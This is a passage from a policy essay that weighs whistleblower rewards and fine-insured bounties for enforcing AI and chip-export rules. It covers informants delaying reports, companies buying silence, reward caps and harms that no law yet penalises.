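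The Senate's bill bars awards for information that a person obtained by breaking criminal law, which should exclude most such brokers. But one of the exceptions applies if the person gave the information to the company's chief legal or compliance officer at least 120 days earlier. As written, it would make someone who stole the information eligible for an award, as well as an auditor who learned of the violation at work. IAPS suggested that the exceptions should perhaps cover only people like the auditor.

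With a fine-insured bounty, the offender and the finder could cheat the insurer. A start-up with $1 million in the bank could commit an offence on purpose, let a friend prove it, and go bankrupt while the friend collected $50 million. An insurer would guard against this by demanding a large deposit or guarantees from the founders. That would also keep out of the market any honest start-ups that could not afford the deposit.

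Paying out the whole fine would make it harder for a company to buy a whistleblower's silence, though. Suppose an engineer can prove an offence that carries a $50 million fine and expects an award of $10 million. A $20 million payment for silence would leave both the engineer and the company better off. If the award were the full $50 million, the company would have to offer more than the fine. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler made this argument for private law enforcement in 1974.

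William Landes and Richard Posner replied the following year that private enforcement would be excessive. A government can deter crime cheaply by setting a high fine and investigating only occasionally. If the fine goes to whoever proves the offence, raising it leads more people to look for offences, and companies may spend too much on avoiding even innocent mistakes. That extra caution is wasteful when the offence is a missing form, but some of it may be worthwhile when the offence is releasing a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

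### Does payment displace conscience?

If almost all whistleblowers act partly from conscience, money might deter some of them. An engineer may be proud to warn the public but reluctant to look as if they betrayed colleagues for money. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The review suggests that experimental results are mixed on whether rewards also weaken moral motives.

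The disagreement may partly reflect how serious the wrongdoing seems. In a 2010 study, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct at work under different laws. They found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already considered the misconduct morally offensive. But the employees were responding to an imagined situation and did not risk losing their jobs.

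Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo reached a more favourable result in a laboratory experiment published in 2020. Participants could report a manager whose fraud benefited the firm at the public's expense. Rewards made them considerably more likely to report the fraud, without substantially weakening the motivating effect of expected approval or disapproval from others. When the public knew less about the harm, the prospect of being judged made people less willing to report. This could deter an AI insider whose evidence concerns a danger few outsiders understand.

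Evidence from real cases also suggests that people can be motivated by both money and conscience. Beri and Baker describe a 2010 study of 26 relators who exposed wrongdoing by drug companies and stood to gain from their suits. They gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, though they may have been flattering themselves, and the study could not include anyone whom the prospect of payment had deterred from reporting. But even if money displaces moral motives in some people, that would undermine a programme only if rewards discouraged more useful reports than they attracted, and the experiments do not suggest that.

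### Waiting for a larger fine

An award based on the size of the fine gives informants a reason to let an offence continue. In a simple example, a smuggler sends $10 million of servers to China each month, BIS fines it twice the value of everything it has sent, and the informant receives 20% of the fine. The award grows by $4 million a month, but each month there is a 10% chance that someone else will report first and leave the informant with nothing.

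After one month the informant could claim $4 million. Waiting another month gives a 90% chance of $8 million, worth $7.2 million on average. Waiting longer keeps raising the expected award until the ninth month, when $90 million of servers have reached China and the award is $36 million. At that point the risk of losing the award cancels the gain from waiting another month.

The Senate's bill discourages delay by making timeliness a factor in setting the award, but any award must still be at least 10% of the fine. An informant who would have received 30%, or $6 million, after one month would receive the same amount at the 10% rate after three months, because the fine would have tripled. BIS can also refuse to pay anything, which is a stronger deterrent, but doing so might discourage people who had waited for good reasons, such as checking their facts.

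A cap on awards would work better. If no award could exceed $10 million, the informant in the example would have no reason to wait beyond the third month. A fixed fine for each offence would remove any reason to wait, since the first person to prove the offence would collect the full amount. That favours Hanson's bounty when there is a single, clear offence. But if the law counted each month's shipment as a separate offence, an investigator might still let several accumulate before going to court.

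In Beri and Baker's sample, at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This is mildly reassuring, although few of them could have earned more by waiting.

### Failures with no fine to share

Each design needs a law that somebody has broken and money that somebody can collect.

| Design | What the finder must show | Where the money comes from | What the finder receives |
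|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Original information that leads to a fine for an export violation | Fines that BIS collects | 10–30% of the fine |
| Beri and Baker's office | Information that leads to a sanction for breaching an AI regulation | Sanctions on the offender | About 10–30%, possibly more |
| Fine-insured bounty | Proof in court of any offence the law defines | The offender's insurer | The fine |

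Insurance makes a fine easier to collect but doesn't help when there is no offence. Under any of the three proposals, a safety tester who reports that their employer has lawfully released a model that can help make a biological weapon would receive nothing. A researcher who documents that a chatbot is isolating thousands of lonely people would also receive nothing, unless a law forbade it.

Beri and Baker describe a whistleblower programme as a way to make other regulations more effective, so it can cover only what those regulations cover. This is a particular weakness for AI, because insiders may recognise a new danger years before lawmakers do. An engineer who discovers a harm that nobody has yet thought to prohibit may have the most valuable information of all. If her warning leads a legislature to ban the behaviour, the next person to report it could earn an award, but she would normally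 get nothing, because a new law seldom punishes what a company did before it passed.

The penalty must also be money. A regulator that responds to a tip by ordering a developer to withdraw or repair its model may protect millions of people, but the order produces no fine to share. To reward the informant, the agency might have to seek a fine as well, even if the developer had cooperated and fixed the problem at once. Similarly, if BIS responded to smuggling by stopping a company from exporting instead of fining it, the clerk who reported the servers would receive nothing.
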